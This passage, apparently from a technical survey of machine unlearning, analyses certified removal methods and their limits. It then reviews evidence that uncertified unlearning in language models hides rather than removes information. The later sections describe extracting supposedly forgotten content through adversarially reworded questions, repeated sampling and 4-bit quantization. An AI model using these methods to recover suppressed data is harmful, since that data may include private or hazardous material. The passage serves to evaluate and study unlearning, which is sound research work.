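Suppose the developer has removed the 9 from the count model, which now predicts 3.35, and then receives a request to remove the 4. The same formula gives a prediction of 2.76, while retraining on the only remaining record, the 2, would give 2. The residual is now 0.76, of which 0.70 is left over from the first removal and 0.06 is new.

Guo and colleagues prove that, in general, the worst-case residual after T removals is T times the bound for one. Removing m records in a single batch is quicker, but the bound grows with m² because the developer computes the Hessian once instead of updating it after each record. Ten deletions multiply the bound by 10 if the developer handles them one at a time and by about 100 in a batch. On MNIST, the bounds computed from the data grew roughly linearly with both methods.

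Old errors persist because the formula uses only the gradient of the record being removed. If the developer recomputes the gradient on all the remaining records before each step, the step also corrects errors left by earlier steps. In the example, the second removal then gives 2.24 instead of 2.76. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (Shang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this version for models with nearly as many parameters as records, and for deletions that eventually add up to a fixed share of the data.

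They find that the number of steps per deletion depends on whether the developer keeps a private, noise-free copy of the model, and on whether the certificate covers each published model separately or the whole sequence together.

| | Each model certified separately | Whole sequence certified |
|---|---|---|
| Private copy allowed | 1 step | 2 steps |
| Only published models kept | 2 steps | 3 steps |

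Without a private copy, each deletion starts from the last published model, and the noise in that model puts it further from the optimum. Certifying a sequence of deletions is harder because an observer can combine information from every release. The noise then has to grow with the square root of the number of deletions, so the developer has to get closer to the optimum first to keep the noise small enough for the model to remain useful. Shang and colleagues also show that, with their settings, fewer steps would not be enough in the worst case.

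Their simulations used logistic regression with 1,200 records, 300 parameters and 300 deletions. In the strictest of the four cases, the model was on average 2.8 units from the retrained one at the start of the last deletion, 0.12 after one step and 0.00002 at the end. In a harder test, 14 of 3,000 deletions still failed the accuracy check after three steps and needed extra optimization. Ordinary gradient descent took at least 125 times as much computation.

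The guarantee is narrower than the original one in two ways. Certified removal, as Guo and colleagues defined it, must hold for every training set, but this result holds only for most sets drawn from a particular random model with Gaussian features. It also assumes that the order of deletions is fixed in advance, so it does not cover people who ask for deletion because of what they saw in a published model.

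### As many parameters as records

The earlier theory works best when records far outnumber parameters. Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions*, explain why it breaks down when they don't. Several analyses assume that the loss on each record curves by at least some fixed amount in every direction. But a record's squared error curves only along its own features. In all other directions, the curvature comes from the record's share of the penalty, which is 2λ/n in their notation and shrinks to zero as the number of records, n, grows.

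Guo and colleagues avoid that assumption by using a total penalty that grows with n. But when there are as many parameters as records, such a penalty would overwhelm the data, so Pandey and colleagues keep the total penalty fixed. In the bound from Theorem 1, λ then shrinks as 1/n, and the bound grows with n instead of falling.

Under weaker assumptions, they prove that one Newton step followed by Gaussian noise is enough for both privacy and accuracy. Zou and colleagues had concluded earlier in 2025 that even a single deletion needs at least two steps. The two results use different guarantees. Zou and colleagues used Laplace noise, which can achieve δ = 0 but gets very large in high dimensions. For 10,000 parameters and a residual bound of r, its typical length is 10,000r/ε, compared with only 100r/ε for Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of r/ε. A second Newton step reduces r enough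 to make the larger noise tolerable.

Pandey and colleagues replace ε and δ with "Gaussian certifiability". Under this standard, distinguishing the altered model from a retrained one must be at least as hard as telling from one draw whether a bell curve with standard deviation 1 is centred on 0 or on ε. In their simulations, with 500 to 5,000 records and an equal number of parameters, the error caused by Gaussian noise fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of parameters, while the error caused by Laplace noise didn't fall.

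They conclude that the older definition made a second step necessary. This seems only partly right, since Shang and colleagues also need just one step in their easiest case, and they use the ordinary definition with ε and δ. Allowing δ to be above zero, and hence allowing Gaussian noise, appears to make the second step unnecessary.

Even with one step, the number of records the developer can remove together must grow more slowly than the fourth root of n. The fourth root of a million is about 32. The theorem gives a growth rate, not an actual limit, but it clearly doesn't cover removing 1% of a large dataset at once. In *High-Dimensional Statistics*, a 2026 survey of open problems, Maleki, Sen and colleagues write that most work on certified unlearning makes assumptions that hold only in low dimensions, and that the fundamental limits are largely unknown.

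### Biased requests

Deletion requests rarely come from a random sample of people. They may come mostly from one country with a new privacy law, or concern one sensitive topic. Guo and Cao (2026), in *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift*, argue that this undermines methods based on the Newton step, which they say implicitly assume random deletions. (This is a different Guo, and Cao is the co-author of the 2015 paper that introduced unlearning.)

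For convex models, the 2020 theorems hold for whichever records the developer removes, so the certificate stays valid even when removal requests are biased. But if the removed records all resemble the 9 in the example, the optimum moves a long way, the step leaves a large residual, and the developer has to add more noise or retrain sooner.

Guo and Cao propose replacing the one long step with several short ones. Before each step, the developer sets a maximum length within which the quadratic approximation should be reliable, a technique called a trust region. If the loss falls much less than predicted, the developer rejects the step and tries a shorter one. Guo and Cao tested this by removing a biased selection of MNIST digits. Their method's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, came within 1.4 points of a retrained model's, compared with 3.9 points for the 2020 method.

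But the test used a small neural network, which the 2020 theorems don't cover. The retrained models also differed by up to 0.75 points between methods, which Guo and Cao acknowledge may explain part of the gap. The result is therefore better evidence that short steps preserve accuracy than that the convex theory fails.

### Missing training data

The clinic in the earlier example kept only its model, so it can't compute H even if Dora supplies her record again. In *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data*, Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) estimate the missing curvature from a surrogate dataset, such as public data that resemble the original. They subtract the forget set's contribution from the surrogate's Hessian and then take the usual step.

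Suppose the clinic borrows four records from another hospital, and their squared conditions add up to 12, while those of its own records added up to 10. Subtracting Dora's 1 leaves 11 instead of 9. The shift becomes −9/11 instead of −1, and w ends at 2.18 instead of 2.

To cover such errors, Basaran and colleagues add Gaussian noise that increases with the statistical distance between the surrogate and the original data. The certificate is valid if the developer knows this distance and the loss meets conditions similar to those of Theorem 1. In a test with a fairly similar surrogate on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, their linear model scored 77.2% on new images, compared with 76.9% for the retrained model.

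But a developer without the original data cannot measure the distance. Basaran and colleagues estimate it by generating imitation data with the trained model and comparing these with the surrogate, which they acknowledge may weaken the guarantee. They also tuned the constants that describe the loss separately for each experiment, which is a second reason the certificates there are approximate. If the estimated distance is too small, the developer adds too little noise and cannot discover the error without the original data.

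## Can a shift be certified in a deep network?

The theorems for linear models need a convex loss, which neural networks don't have. Researchers have proved removal theorems for networks, but the guarantees in the work described here are either too weak to mean much or limited to very small networks.

### What goes wrong without convexity

Suppose a model predicts w² for everyone. The loss for a value y is ½(w² − y)², and the training values are 0, 0 and 9. The best prediction is their mean, 3, so w can be 1.73 or −1.73. Training reaches the positive value if w starts above zero and the negative value if w starts below. If the developer then has to remove both zeros, the retrained model predicts 9, and its w is 3 or −3, again depending on the start.

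A shift from 1.73 to 3 would therefore match one retraining run exactly and miss another by 6, even though both runs make the same predictions. Large networks have enormous numbers of such equivalent solutions. The order of the records and when training stops also affect which one a network reaches.

The Newton step from the previous section doesn't even reach 3. At w = 1.73 the gradient on the retain set is about −20.8 and the curvature, 6w² − 18, is zero, so the formula divides by zero. At a slightly smaller w the curvature would be negative, and the step would lower w instead of raising it. These values are contrived, but flat and downward-curving directions are common in real networks. Even where the step exists, *On Newton's Method to Unlearn Neural Networks* (2024) warns that the method may not converge when the trained parameters are far from the optimum for the retain set.

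The size of the Hessian is also a problem. ResNet-18, a small image classifier by current standards, has about 11 million parameters, so its Hessian has more than 10¹⁴ entries.

### Certifying only the last layer

One workaround is to freeze the network and alter only its last layer. With the usual losses and a penalty on large weights, the last layer is a linear model with a convex loss, so the earlier theorems apply. Guo and colleagues did this in their 2020 tests on scene images and film reviews.

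But the certificate then compares two last layers that receive the same features. Suppose the clinic trains an image network on its patients' scans, including Dora's, and later removes her from the last layer. At best, the clinic gets the last layer it would have had by retraining that layer on the other patients' features. Dora's scan also helped train the earlier layers, which produce those features. Since both last layers receive the same features, the certificate doesn't cover her influence on them.

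Last-layer certification is sound only if the features come from data that nobody will ask the developer to remove, or if the developer protected the features separately, for example with differential privacy.

### Damped Newton steps

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, tried to make the Newton step work for the whole network. They add a constant λ to the curvature in every direction:

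w̃ = w* − (H + λI)⁻¹g

Here g is the gradient on the retain set, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This λ is unrelated to the penalty λ in the theorems for linear models. If λ is larger than the strongest curvature in H, whether upward or downward, then H + λI curves upward in every direction and has an inverse. Guo and Cao compare the damping to a penalty on large weights, but the damping appears only in the step and doesn't change what the network was trained to minimize.

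In the example, the damped step raises w by 20.8/λ. With λ = 16.4, w reaches the correct value of 3; with λ = 5, it overshoots to 5.9; and with λ = 1,000, it barely changes. The developer can't tell which λ is right without already knowing the correct w. *On Newton's Method to Unlearn Neural Networks* proposes solving for the damping with a further iteration instead of setting it by hand.

The second change caps the length of the parameter vector at C. Whenever a training step takes the parameters beyond that length, the training program scales them back. The third change avoids building H by estimating the effect of its inverse from a random sample of retained records, which was 470 times faster than exact inversion on the smallest network. At removal time, the developer therefore needs the forget set to compute the gradient and some of the retain set to estimate the curvature. Finally,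 the developer adds Gaussian noise in proportion to a bound on the error.

Before allowing for the estimated Hessian and for training that stops early, that bound is

distance from the retrained model ≤ 2C(MC + λ)/(λ + λ_min)

where M limits how fast the curvature can change and λ_min is the smallest curvature in any direction. The theorem needs no convexity, but its bound is too loose to be useful. If the loss is flat or curves downward in some direction, λ_min is zero or negative, and the bound can't be smaller than 2C. But the length cap alone already guarantees 2C, because two points in a ball of radius C can't be further apart than that. A developer who skipped the Newton step and only added noise would have an equally good guarantee.

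The measurements also suggest that the step brought the model no closer to the retrained one. For a convolutional network on the CIFAR-10 photographs, C was 20, so the cap alone gives a bound of 40. At λ = 1,000, the calculated bound was 46.96 and the measured distance from the retrained model was 26.17. Without damping, the distance was 26.51. The smallest distance came with the largest λ tested, which makes the step almost vanish. For comparison, two vectors of length 20 at right angles are about 28 apart.

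Even the figure of 46.96 seems too low. In a footnote, Zhang and colleagues added a missing factor of about λ to the part of the bound that covers the estimated Hessian. With their settings, the corrected formula gives more than 2,000 for a network of a million parameters, so the published figure appears to come from the uncorrected one.

Some of the theorem's conditions also fail in the experiments. The theorem requires the curvature to change smoothly, but ResNet-18 normally uses ReLU units, whose response has a sharp corner. The team set M to 1 and λ_min to 0 by hand because the true values are intractable. For the network trained on MNIST digits, they estimated the largest curvature at about 12 but used λ = 1. They argue that the certificate holds for any choice of these constants and that only its calculated level may be imprecise, but a certificate gives no information beyond its level.

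### What an observer could infer from that certificate

Zhang and colleagues chose noise small enough to keep the models accurate, then calculated the ε and δ it certified. They report ε from 100 to 5,000 and δ from 0.1 to 1. At δ = 1, any method satisfies the definition, since no probability exceeds 1.

At the strict end of both ranges, ε = 100 and δ = 0.1. An observer who starts from even odds can then be right with a probability of up to

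1 − (1 − δ)/(e^ε + 1)

which leaves about three errors in 10⁴⁴ guesses. The certificate thus permits near-certainty about whether the developer removed a record. That doesn't mean a real attacker would succeed, only that the certificate doesn't rule it out.

For the CIFAR-10 network, ε seems to be above the reported range. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.001, and the error bound can't be below 40. At δ = 0.1, the paper's formula multiplies the bound by 2.25 and divides by the standard deviation, so ε is at least 90,000. The textbook version of that formula holds only for ε below 1, and larger values require more noise than the formula gives.

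The models lost almost no accuracy, but they changed very little. The team removed 1,000 random images from each model. On CIFAR-10, the network's F1 score on new images was 83.04 both before and after the removal. Its score on the removed images fell from 87.97 to 87.83, while a retrained network scored 82.67. The largest network, a ResNet-18 trained on house numbers, fell from 93.26 to 92.94 on new images. Its score on the removed images ended closer to the retrained network's (93.73 against 93.13).

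The team also ran a membership inference attack. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 78.0% on the certified network and 79.8% on the retrained one. The retrained network never saw the removed images, so the lower score can't mean that the certified network removed them better. According to the team, the attack scored lower because it learned from retrained models and transferred less well to others.

### Fisher scrubbing

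Noise can also remove the information without a shift. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) first derived a correction that is exact for a quadratic loss even if training stopped early, and that becomes the Newton step once training has converged. The Hessian required too much computation in a deep network, so they replaced it with the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the network's predictions are to each parameter. They kept only one number per parameter, which was too crude for a Newton step, so they added noise to the parameters without shifting them.

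The amount of noise added to each parameter depends on its sensitivity F, calculated on the retain set. In the formula, the standard deviation of the noise is proportional to F^(−1/4), so a parameter with F = 10,000 gets a tenth of the noise of one with F = 1. F^(−1/2) worked better in the experiments, and would reduce the noise to a hundredth. The parameters that matter most for the retained records stay nearly intact, while the noise overwrites those that mattered only for the forget set. In the digit experiments, the procedure destroyed some filters that had specialized in recognizing 5s.

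Golatkar and colleagues give an upper bound on the remaining information in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), rather than an ε and δ. The bound is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the scrubbed model and a retrained model with the same kind of noise, which measures how different the two distributions are. By a standard inequality, if the bound is one nat, an observer who starts from even odds can be right at most 85% of the time. At two nats or more, the inequality sets no limit.

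On a small logistic regression problem, less than one nat of information remained. For 100 images removed from a CIFAR-10 network, the bound was 33,400 nats, which is about 6,000 bytes, or 60 bytes per image. The true amount could be far smaller, but the bound can't establish that. The error on new images rose from 14.4% to 19.8%, compared with 14.6% for the retrained network, and the error on the retained images rose from zero to 8%. For an entire class removed from the network, the bound was 458,100 nats.

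The bound also assumes that training is stable, meaning that two runs with the same random seed end with similar parameters even if one lacks the forget set. To get this stability, the team pretrained the network on a different set of images and used the removal method only for data from the later fine-tuning. The bound does not cover the pretraining images. It also depends on the distance to the retrained parameters, so the developer can calculate it only after retraining, which already produces a model without the forget set.

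Although Fisher scrubbing was uncertified, the scrubbed networks took longer to relearn the removed images than networks treated with simpler methods, and their relearning times were closer to a retrained network's. But *Forgetting Outside the Box* (2020) reports that Fisher scrubbing causes high error on retained and new images for a given level of forgetting. Scrubbing may also make the removed data more noticeable than leaving the network alone would.

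### Noisy fine-tuning

*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) avoids the Hessian. The developer first scales the parameter vector down to a length of at most C₀, then takes T fine-tuning steps on the retain set. Each step scales the gradient down to a length of at most C₁, multiplies it by the learning rate γ, subtracts the result from the parameters, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every parameter. Ordinary fine-tuning then restores the accuracy. This last stage can't weaken the guarantee, because it uses neither the forget set nor the original model.

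To see why this works, imagine the same procedure starting from a retrained model. After the first scaling, the two models are at most 2C₀ apart. A single step can push them at most 2γC₁ further apart, whatever the loss looks like, because neither gradient is longer than C₁. After T steps the noise has to hide a gap of at most 2(C₀ + γC₁T), and it has had T chances to do so. The theorem therefore requires

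σ² = 9 ln(1/δ)(C₀ + γC₁T)² / (ε²T)

More steps reduce the noise needed in each one until T reaches C₀/(γC₁). Beyond that, the growing gap outweighs the benefit. In a second version of the theorem, each step also shrinks the parameters toward zero, so the influence of the starting point fades exponentially.

This theorem assumes nothing about convexity, smoothness or the original training method. But it requires access to the retain set, and it covers a sequence of deletions only if people don't choose their requests in response to earlier models.

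The networks in the main experiments had about 4,000 parameters for MNIST and 20,000 for CIFAR-10, and the forget set was a random 10% of the data. Koloskova and colleagues state ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 for all of them. The noisy steps reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to almost zero. Subsequent fine-tuning then recovered it faster than retraining from scratch did:

| CIFAR-10 accuracy | Passes over the data when retraining | Passes with clipped gradients and noise |
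|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 4 |
| 40% | 18 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 23 |

The saving grows from a third at 30% accuracy to 44% at 40%, then falls to 23% at 50%. With more computation, retraining gradually closes the gap. Very little of the original network survives the noisy steps. In one of the MNIST settings, the procedure shrinks the original parameter vector to a length of 0.01, then adds noise of 0.028 to each of the 4,000 parameters. The noise vector is about 1.8 long, 180 times the length of the shrunken parameter vector. In the CIFAR-10 run that the team plots in detail, each of the 30 steps halves the parameters before adding noise. The team takes the quick recovery as a sign that some useful information survives, but that is hard to believe after 30 halvings. The procedure may simply produce a good random starting point.

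The listed noise levels also appear too low for the stated certificate. The MNIST setting above uses a single step, with gradients clipped to 100 and a learning rate of 0.0001. The two models can end up 0.04 apart, with 0.02 from the first scaling and 0.02 from the step. That gap is 1.41 standard deviations of the noise, so an observer who knows both candidate models and starts from even odds can be right 76% of the time. The limit at ε = 1 would be 73%, so the shortfall makes little difference to an even-odds guess.

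The difference is bigger in rare cases. At δ = 0.00001, this much noise gives an ε of about 6.6, so an observer's suspicion could rise from 1% to 88%. Reaching ε = 1, where it could rise only to 2.7%, would take about five times as much noise. The CIFAR-10 settings follow the same pattern. Performance was significantly worse in tests labeled ε = 0.1, which come to about 1.8 by the same calculation.

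This also affects the comparison with the simplest baseline, which scales the original parameters down once and adds noise once. That baseline received the full noise that ε = 1 requires, so some of the advantage over it may come from a weaker guarantee.

### How large a certified network has been

In Koloskova and colleagues' theorem, the noise per parameter doesn't depend on the number of parameters, but the length of the whole noise vector grows with the square root of that number. At 0.028 per parameter, the length would be about 890 for a network of a billion parameters, while what remains of the original network would still have a length of 0.01. An observer who knows which direction to look in can still detect that remnant, but it's of little use as a starting point for training. Koloskova and colleagues name this dependence on size as the main obstacle to scaling up.

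For a larger network, the team again trained only the last layers, putting a new three-layer head of roughly 20,000 parameters on a frozen ResNet-18 pretrained on public images. Because the head has several layers, its loss isn't convex, so the theorems for linear models don't cover it. The team says the certificate applies to the whole model, which is right as long as nobody needs to remove any of the public images. But the method saved little computation. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the head took 32 passes over the data to reach 60% accuracy, and retraining it took 34. A head trained with differential privacy never got above 20%, even at ε = 50.

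Certification has reached billion-parameter models in the same way, through frozen features. *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses features from a 3-billion-parameter model but certifies only a ridge regression head on top of them.

| | Largest network | What the guarantee covers | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | ResNet-18, 11 million parameters | All parameters | ε of 100 or more, with δ of 0.1 or more |
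| Golatkar and colleagues | A reduced ResNet-18 | All parameters, but only for the fine-tuning data | At most 46,000 nats about 100 images |
| Koloskova and colleagues | 20,000 parameters | All parameters | ε = 1 stated, about 6.6 from the listed noise |
| Koloskova and colleagues | ResNet-18 with a new head | The head | ε = 1 stated |
| Zhao and colleagues | 3 billion parameters | The ridge head | A proved maximum distance from the retrained head |

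In these studies, the largest network with a certificate that covers all its parameters at a single-digit ε has about 20,000 parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model is 150,000 times as large, but its certificate doesn't cover the parameters that account for most of its size.

Zhao and colleagues address a different weakness that affects even the linear case. The theorems assume exact real numbers, but computers store rounded ones. The service updates its rounded totals after each deletion, and they slowly drift from the true totals for the remaining records. A new head can then solve the stored equations with zero residual, and so pass a check based on them and be approved for release, even though it is too far from the retrained head.

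Their remedy is to maintain a proven bound on the drift and include it in the final check. For a ridge head, the program maintains an approximate inverse of the Hessian and a bound on its error, and uses both to bound the distance to the exact retrained head. Each deletion takes about d² operations for d features, compared with d³ for rebuilding the inverse. If the bound on the distance exceeds a tolerance the developer fixed in advance, the service either withholds the model or repairs it and checks again. For penalized logistic regression heads, the check computes the bound by dividing the size of the remaining gradient by the minimum curvature.

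In experiments, this check prevented false releases that the stored-equation check had allowed. By default, though, it proves only that the shifted head is close to the retrained head. A model can be very close to the retrained one and still reveal that someone asked for deletion, as with the clinic's 2.01, so the developer must also add noise to get a certificate in terms of ε and δ.

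## Do uncertified shifts remove information or hide it?

No certificate with a useful ε covers all the parameters of a large language model, so developers who want to remove information use shifts that they can only test afterwards. Most of these methods train the model a little longer with a loss that makes it do worse on the forget set. This can stop the model from giving an answer that its parameters still contain, and most recent evidence suggests that this is the usual result.

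### How the methods calculate the shift

Amnesiac unlearning, the 2021 method of Graves and colleagues that reverses recorded updates, subtracts the stored change Δ of every batch that contained part of the forget set:

w_u = w − (sum of the stored Δ for those batches)

In the clinic's model, the result can be far off. The training program takes steps of 0.01 times the gradient and gets very close to w = 3 within 30 steps. Suppose it runs for 100 steps and stores Dora's share of each one. In each late step, her record pushes w up by 0.18 and the other three push it down by 0.18, so w stays still while her shares keep adding up. After 100 steps they total 18.3, and subtracting them from w gives −15.3 instead of 2. The other patients' updates were partly corrections of hers, and the method leaves those corrections in. The error is small only if the forget set contributed few updates.

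Gradient ascent needs no records of the training. It takes the loss L_F on the forget set and moves the parameters uphill:

w ← w + η∇L_F(w)

Here ∇L_F is the gradient and η is the step size. For Dora's record with η = 0.01, w falls from 3 to 2.06 after five steps and 1.86 after six, passing the correct value of 2. It keeps falling because a prediction can always get worse, and it reaches −12.2 after 50 steps.

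Developers therefore often combine ascent on the forget set with ordinary descent on the retain set, which amounts to minimizing L_R − L_F. For the clinic, this does have a minimum, but a bad one, which is at w = −3 if each loss is an average over its own records.

Negative preference optimization (NPO), which Ruiqi Zhang and colleagues proposed for language models in 2024, makes the ascent fade out. For each question in the forget set, the loss is

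L = (2/β) log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where p is the probability that the current model gives the forget set's answer, p₀ is the probability that the original model gave it, and β is a setting. The loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent update multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β), where r = p/p₀. That factor is 1 at the start. With β = 0.1, it drops to 0.18 once the answer is ten billion times less likely, which for an answer of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) means that each token is about a third as likely as before. A variant called SimNPO drops the comparison with the original model, and another, AltPO, also rewards plausible alternative answers.

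Selective synaptic dampening (SSD), by Foster and colleagues, involves no further training. It measures the importance of each parameter by the average squared gradient, once for the forget set (I_F) and once for all the data (I_D). This is the same kind of sensitivity score that Golatkar and colleagues used for Fisher scrubbing. If I_F is more than α times I_D, the parameter shrinks:

w_i ← w_i × min(λI_D/I_F, 1)

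For the clinic, I_F is 324 for Dora and I_D is 122. With α = 2 and λ = 1, SSD lowers w from 3 to 1.13, which is too far. If Ana left instead, retraining would raise w to 3.11, but SSD can't raise it. SSD relies on the rule of thumb that a parameter important to the forget set should be nearer to zero.

Saliency unlearning (SalUn), by Fan and colleagues, restricts which parameters can move. The developer computes the gradient of the forget-set loss and makes a mask m, which is 1 for parameters whose gradient is at least as large as a threshold and 0 for the rest. The update is

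w_u = w + m ⊙ Δ

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. For a classifier, the developer finds Δ by training on the forget set with random wrong labels and on the retain set with correct ones. The mask limits the damage to everything else, but it doesn't change what the training aims for, which is wrong answers.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on a language model's activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. Li and colleagues introduced it in 2024, together with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The loss is

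L = ‖h(x_F) − cu‖² + α‖h(x_R) − h₀(x_R)‖²

Here h gives the activations at a chosen layer, h₀ gives those of the original model, u is a fixed random direction and c sets its length. The first term pushes the activations for forget-set text x_F toward u, so that later layers receive meaningless input. The second keeps the activations for other text x_R where they were. A retrained model would instead process the forget-set text much as it processes any unfamiliar text.

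### Why ascent can make a model worse

*Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) traces the failures of gradient ascent to the fact that the forget and retain sets are rarely independent.

The simplest case is a forget set chosen at random. A retrained model has not seen those records, so its accuracy on them should be about the same as on a test set. For n records, the chance that the two accuracies differ by g or more is at most 2e^(−2ng²). With 1,000 records and a gap of five percentage points, the chance is at most 1.3%. Gradient ascent that pushes accuracy on the forget set far below test accuracy has therefore almost certainly moved the model away from the retrained one. It also lowers accuracy on new data, because a random forget set resembles the rest of the data.

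Most requests aren't random, so Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also analyze a version of logistic regression with an averaged loss and a penalty on large weights. Suppose there are 100 records, ten of them in the forget set. One weight depends on just 21 records, which all support a positive value, and only one of those 21 is in the forget set. With their formulas and a penalty of 0.1, the results are:

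| | Weight |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.875 |
| Retrained model | 0.902 |
| Combined descent and ascent | 0.643 |

Retraining raises the weight slightly, because the supporting records go from 21% of the data to 22.2%. Ascent lowers the weight, because it counts the forgotten record against a pattern that 20 retained records still support. The weight ends almost ten times as far from the retrained value as it was in the original model. Stopping early doesn't help with this weight, since even the first step lowers it.

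The proof covers only a range of forget-set sizes, and it depends on averaging the losses and on the penalty. In the clinic's model, which sums its losses and has no penalty, the first step of ascent is in the right direction. But the size of the error may matter more than the direction. When other records repeat what the forget set contains, the original model is already close to the retrained one, and ascent can do a lot of harm.

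Their last example is a tiny classifier with two parameters and four clusters of points along a line: five negative, four positive, one negative and four positive. The developer wants to remove two points from the last cluster. Retraining keeps the original boundary, which classifies 11 of the remaining 12 points correctly. With combined descent and ascent, the two forgotten points cancel the two retained ones beside them, so the classifier behaves as if the last cluster were empty. The resulting boundary fits the other ten retained points but misclassifies those two. It is a separate local minimum, so fine-tuning on the retain set afterwards doesn't restore the original boundary.

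Mavrothalassitis and colleagues compared the predictions of 100 altered image classifiers with those of 100 retrained ones, for several forget sets from CIFAR-10. Most settings either left the classifiers almost unchanged or ruined them. For one forget set, some runs of combined descent and ascent got closer to retraining without breaking the model, but they needed about 25% as much computation as full retraining to remove 0.2% of the data. Some runs of plain ascent also seemed to work when the forget set was ten random images, but a developer could have identified those runs only by comparing them with retrained models, which nobody would have in practice.

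The criticism doesn't apply to Newton steps or to the certified noisy fine-tuning of the previous section, since neither tries to make the model worse on the forget set. It seems to apply in part to NPO and to training on wrong labels. NPO's shrinking updates limit the damage, but if the forget set is random, there is still no reason to make its answers less likely at all.

### Six methods and 200 fictitious authors

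*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, tests whether a model that passes the standard tests still outputs the information under more determined questioning. The team used TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Because the authors don't exist, a model can learn about them only from this data. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open language model, on all 4,000 answers and then tried to remove 2, 10 or 20 authors.

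Four of the six methods are shifts: NPO, SimNPO, AltPO and RMU. The other two change no parameters. ICUL puts examples with wrong answers in the prompt, and SPUL adds a learned prompt made of numbers instead of words.

The main standard measure is Forget Quality, which compares the altered model with one trained without the removed authors. A score near 1 means a statistical test found no difference in how the two models rate correct and incorrect answers. For the second test, another language model reworded the questions in eight adversarial styles and kept revising the attempts that failed. A judge model, fine-tuned on TOFU, then scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how much of the true answer it revealed. Gupta and colleagues counted any score above 0.2 as a leak.

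| Method | Forget Quality, 2 authors | 10 authors | 20 authors | Leaks, 2 authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.965 | 0.942 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.924 | 0.984 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.988 | 0.994 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.466 | 0.581 | 84.3% |
| ICUL | 0.405 | 0.088 | 0.006 | Not tested |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.006 | 0.001 | Not tested |
| No unlearning | – | – | – | 87.5% |

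By the standard measure, three of the shifts produce models nearly indistinguishable from retrained ones. Under adversarial questioning, these models leaked information only 12 to 15 percentage points less often than the unaltered model.

Part of the gap comes from how little Forget Quality can detect. It is a p-value, so a high score means that the test failed to find a difference, which doesn't prove there is none. With two authors there are only 40 questions, so the two models' distributions have to differ by about 30 percentage points somewhere before the test rejects at the usual 5% level. With 20 authors and 400 questions, about 10 points is enough, so the high scores in that column are better evidence. But the team ran the adversarial test only on two authors.

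Another standard measure, based on membership inference, already conflicted with Forget Quality. Its ideal score is zero. On the two-author task, NPO scored 29 and SimNPO scored 4, though both looked excellent by Forget Quality.

The study also gives no baseline leak rate for a model trained without the two authors. Such a model would sometimes guess correctly. The paper's main example is a SimNPO model that gives Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which anyone could guess from the name. Other answers are much harder to explain as guesses. An AltPO model correctly gave the Prix Goncourt as an award the same author had won, and an NPO model reproduced a long sentence about another author's parents word for word.

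The judge also made mistakes. One of the researchers checked ten answers without seeing the scores and agreed with the judge on seven. In two of the three errors, the judge counted an invented answer as a leak. In one of these, the model said an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, but in the data they were a florist and a game developer.

RMU's leak rate of 84.3% looks especially doubtful. Three of the ten checked answers came from RMU models. Two of them described an invented novelist as an expert on computer programming, and the third mostly elaborated on what the question had already mentioned. Their scores were 0.189, 0.213 and 0.214, so two barely counted as leaks. Three answers are too few to be sure, but RMU's leak rate may be high partly because of where the threshold happens to be.

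Two findings support the overall result. Across all 1,280 answers, the judge's scores correlated closely (0.92) with a simple count of shared wording, so they aren't arbitrary. Most leaks also probably weren't lucky guesses, because then the same easy questions should leak whatever the method. The scores on matching questions were almost uncorrelated between some methods, and the highest correlation was 0.29.

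The team also asked the original questions in seven other languages. Only 2.95% of the answers counted as leaks, but this test used a different rule, based only on shared wording. No answers in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese counted as leaks. If the answers were compared with English ones, this may reflect the difference in scripts more than the models' behavior.

### Sampling and rounding

Asking an ordinary question many times may be enough to recover suppressed information. Standard tests usually check only the model's most likely answer, whereas a chatbot normally picks each word partly at random. If a suppressed answer has a 2% chance of appearing each time, it has an 87% chance of appearing at least once in 100 tries. *Leak@k*, a paper from the 2026 ICML conference, measured this effect on three benchmarks and found that forgotten information reliably resurfaced with almost all existing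 methods. A model is also more likely to guess correctly at least once in 100 tries, so the fair comparison is again with a retrained model given the same number of tries.

Companies often store a finished model with fewer digits per parameter to save memory. In 2024, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that reducing models to 4 bits per parameter brought back much of what unlearning had suppressed. *Reversing unlearning with compression techniques* describes a replication with another benchmark, TOFU, and a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

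A likely reason is that the shifts are small. Four bits allow only 16 values. If those are 0.1 apart, and unlearning moved a parameter from 0.42 to 0.44, both round to 0.4 and the shift disappears. Eight bits allow 256 values, enough to keep the two apart. This fits the results in *DurableUn* (2026), a study of seven methods on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. Rounding to 4 bits brought forgotten content back, even in models that had passed a check at 16 bits, while rounding to 8 bits did not.

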